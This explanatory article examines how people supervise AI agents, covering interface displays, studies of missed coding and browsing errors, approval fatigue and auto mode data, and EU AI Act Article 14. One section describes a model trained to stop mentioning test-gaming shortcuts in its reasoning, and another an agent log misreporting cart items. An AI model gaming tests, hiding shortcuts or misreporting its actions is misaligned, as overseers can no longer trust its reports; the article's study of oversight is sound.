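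The signallers had learned from experience much of what a transparent display would show a newcomer. But even after five years or more, they disagreed about how easy automatic route setting (ARS) was to understand. Showing the next planned route would probably add little for those who could already predict it, but it could help the others decide when to step in.

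## Supervising AI agents

A railway signaller who has worked with the same program for five years can often predict what it will do next, but people who supervise AI agents rarely get the chance to learn an agent's behaviour that well. Today's AI agents are large language models with tools that let them edit files, run commands or use a web browser. An agent may get a different task every day and may approach the same task differently the second time, so its supervisor depends heavily on what the interface shows.

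### Where a wrong assumption could come to light

Suppose a developer asks an agent to write a program that calculates what each gym member owes, run it on the live database and email the members their balances. Approved charges should raise a balance, refunds should lower it, and cancelled charges should not count. The agent wrongly assumes it can ignore refunds as well as cancelled charges. If the gym charges a member £50 and then refunds it, the program calculates a balance of £50 when the member owes nothing. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted a similar mistake in one of their experimental tasks, though without the live database or the emails.

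| Display | What the developer might see | Can the developer still undo the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Add up approved charges, skipping refunds and cancellations" | Yes, nothing has happened yet |
| Written reasoning | "Refunded charges are no longer owed, so I can leave refunds out" | Yes, the agent has only started writing code |
| Code changes | A line that skips every entry marked "refund" | Yes, by restoring the previous version |
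| Approval request | A command to run the program on the live database | Yes, by refusing |
| Log of actions | "1,240 balances updated, 1,240 emails sent" | Only partly: a backup restores the balances, but nobody can recall the emails |

The mistake is easiest to catch in the plan, but only if the plan is detailed enough to show it. "Calculate each member's balance" would be a reasonable step, and the agent might not make its assumption about refunds until it writes the code. The code changes are certain to contain the mistake, but to spot it the developer has to read them and know how refunds should work.

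The approval request is the developer's last chance to prevent any harm, yet it contains almost no evidence of the problem. It names a program and a database, and both the request and the log would look the same if the program were correct. The time available for recovery ends when the first email goes out. The developer could extend that time by telling the agent to work on a copy of the database and save the emails as drafts.

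Test results can also mislead. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found developers treating test results as guarantees that an agent's code was correct. But code that mishandles refunds can pass a test that doesn't include one, even though testing a £50 charge followed by a £50 refund would expose the mistake.

### Visible formulas and large mistakes

Before language-model agents were common, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Some saw only the model's predictions. Others saw the same predictions along with the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, for example.

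People who saw a short formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely. Seeing the formula also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The model overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it did not account for how unusual that combination was. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who could not.

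The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In their last experiment they added a note pointing out the unusual combination, and the disadvantage almost disappeared. The result depends largely on one apartment, which the researchers invented, so it does not show that visible formulas generally do harm. It does suggest that interfaces should point out what is unusual about a case as well as how the model works. At the gym, the equivalent would be a note that none of the tests includes a refund.

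### Flawed plans that look right

Flaws in an agent's plan can be hard to see, even though the plan is easier to read than a formula. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people supervised an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or booking flights. Three of the agent's six plans had flaws. The agent used GPT-3.5, which was already an old model. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions one by one, some could do both and the rest could do neither.

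Participants who could not edit the plans trusted correct and flawed ones equally often, 87% of the time on average, so their sensitivity to the difference was about zero. One flawed plan, for buying euros and selling dollars, put both transactions into a single step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step. The agent never succeeded with that plan, yet at least 80% of these participants trusted it. Trusting a flawed plan was not always unreasonable, since another of the three flawed plans produced the right result 78% of the time without any human help.

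Letting people edit the plans had mixed effects. On the currency task, the success rate rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. On the alarm task, where the plan was already correct, the rate fell from 95% to 75% when participants could edit the plan but not the actions.

Correcting individual actions helped on one task, planning a trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. It succeeded 6% of the time on its own and 23% when participants could step in. Participants may have found it easier to check a specific itinerary against the request than to predict from a plan what the agent would do. Approving a plan does not guarantee that later steps will go right, because about a third of the runs with a top-rated plan still went wrong.

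### Reviewing an agent's finished work

Many people would rather leave an agent running and check the result afterwards. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) with Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that uses a web browser. The interface shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. In the first of three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it instead, and only three of those participants noticed.

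The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, which fits the flowchart's poor result. A flowchart can show a sensible series of steps without showing that the agent carried one out badly, much like the list of completed steps in the reactor start-up experiment.

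The third study compared the full interface with and without the checklist built in. Overall accuracy rose from 73% without it to 77% with it. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either version, and that the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. This is the Recommender pattern again, although 12 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

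Participants who found an error did so faster with the checklist, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But those who missed an error were more confident with the checklist, rating their certainty at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The researchers suspect that the checklist's green ticks contributed to this confidence. A requirement got a tick if the agent had recorded it as met, even if the agent was wrong.

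### Silent defects in code

Dissanayake and colleagues measured how often people catch a coding agent's mistakes when nothing draws attention to them. Each of the 36 participants supervised the agent on six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

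Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed. The researchers also traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage reached | Cases, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Tested or examined something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
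| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The biggest drop is from checking the code at all to checking something relevant. Few people accepted the code without checking it, but many reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In the gym example, neither check would necessarily reveal the missing refunds. A more thoughtful test, with a cancelled charge, would still miss them.

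Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that interfaces should highlight which requirements remain untested. That would help at the stage where most attempts failed, but the experiment did not compare displays, so it provides no evidence that the idea works.

Knowledge of the programming language mattered more than experience with agents. Beginners in the language fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while frequent users of agents did no better than infrequent users. Results also varied by task. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% in another, so the 39% average is not a general detection rate.

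Participants also improved after seeing their results halfway through, from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often, but they targeted their checks better. A visible failure seemed to have a shorter effect. Participants fixed half of the silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so this is only a hint that one success can end a period of vigilance.

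### Approvals and interruptions in everyday use

Software companies have much more data on how people supervise agents, though they usually do not know whether the agent was right. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

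Users also change their settings as they gain experience, which Anthropic examined in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users.

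Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence of closer monitoring. Users who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing, but once they turn approvals off they can stop it only by interrupting, so interruptions would rise even if they objected to the same actions as before. Anthropic also notes that some users may just have been changing a default setting they never liked. To settle the question, researchers would need to count refusals and interruptions together and compare the total with the number of actions that should have been stopped.

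Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, but this alone does not prove complacency. If nearly all of the commands are harmless, that approval rate could be about right, and under the expected-value model of checking, most of them may not be worth reading. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they do not approve everything. However, they may also reject a plan because they want something different, whereas a routine command leaves less to disagree with.

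The same report describes a more informative experiment, in which the right answer was known. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with complacency. However, the testers had less to lose than real developers because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to support a change to its product.

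That change replaced most permission requests with an automated check called auto mode, which became the default for many users in August 2026. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so using both would have raised the figure to just under 90%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

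In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constant approval requests do not make people safe, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through. He asked for more independent confirmation. He also doubted that any check like auto mode's could stop an agent from following ordinary-looking instructions to download a malicious package, and preferred to limit the data and tools an agent can reach.

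Automated checks make approval requests much rarer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. Cursor's *Auto-review* describes a similar mode that interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats. People may read a rare request more carefully than the fiftieth of the day, but neither company has published evidence that they do.

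These checks also look for dangerous actions, not mistakes in the work. The gym's developer asked for the database update and the emails, so an automated check would probably not block them, and the balances would still be wrong. Someone has to catch that mistake in the plan, the code or the tests. Dhanorkar found that besides approving actions, developers supervise agents by setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the results.

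Giving up approvals can therefore be a sensible change in how people monitor agents, particularly if approvals catch only about one dangerous command in seven. It becomes complacency if people replace approvals with nothing, or only glance at a passing test. The field data do not show how often this complacency occurs.

### When written reasoning leaves out the cause

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text is not a reliable record of why they acted, though a supervisor can easily mistake it for one. A model can be influenced by something missing from that text, even when the explanation reads well. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues list this among the known problems with explanations from generative AI. The Recommender's graph, by contrast, came from the same calculation as its advice, so anything missing from the graph was also missing from the calculation.

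Training could widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes in its reasoning. A company might penalise a model in training whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as making a test pass without fixing the fault. The model can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. For example, it might go from taking 40 shortcuts in every 100 tasks and mentioning 30 of them to taking 35 and mentioning 5. Anyone judging it by its reasoning alone would think it had almost stopped taking shortcuts. Some AI safety researchers therefore advise companies not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

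A problem that appears in the agent's reasoning is therefore much stronger evidence than the absence of one. If the gym's agent writes that it is ignoring refunds, the developer has found a problem, but the developer still needs to look at the code when the agent writes nothing about them.

The same caution applies to an agent's description of its actions. In the first Magentic-UI study, a participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart, although the browser showed two. A log that the browser or operating system records is better evidence than one that the agent writes, just as a second sensor is better evidence than a more detailed display of the first sensor's readings.

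### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is used for. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while one that writes ordinary business software would not.

The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. The system must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. How much oversight a system needs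 depends on its risks, its autonomy and the setting.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. Dissanayake's participants knew the automatic checks were incomplete but still failed to fix most of the silent defects. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, so a provider could warn about automation bias without showing that the warning helps anyone catch more errors. Tests with planted mistakes, like those in the coding experiments, would be a more convincing way to show that oversight works.

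How well an operator can intervene also depends on what designers decide beforehand. If the gym's developer pressed a stop button halfway through, the agent would send no more emails, but 620 members would already have received theirs, and any with a refund would have been told the wrong balance. If the agent drafted the emails before sending any, the developer could reverse the mistake as well as stop it.

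Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Commission proposed postponing it along with other obligations, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, and the EU has since adopted the delay. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.
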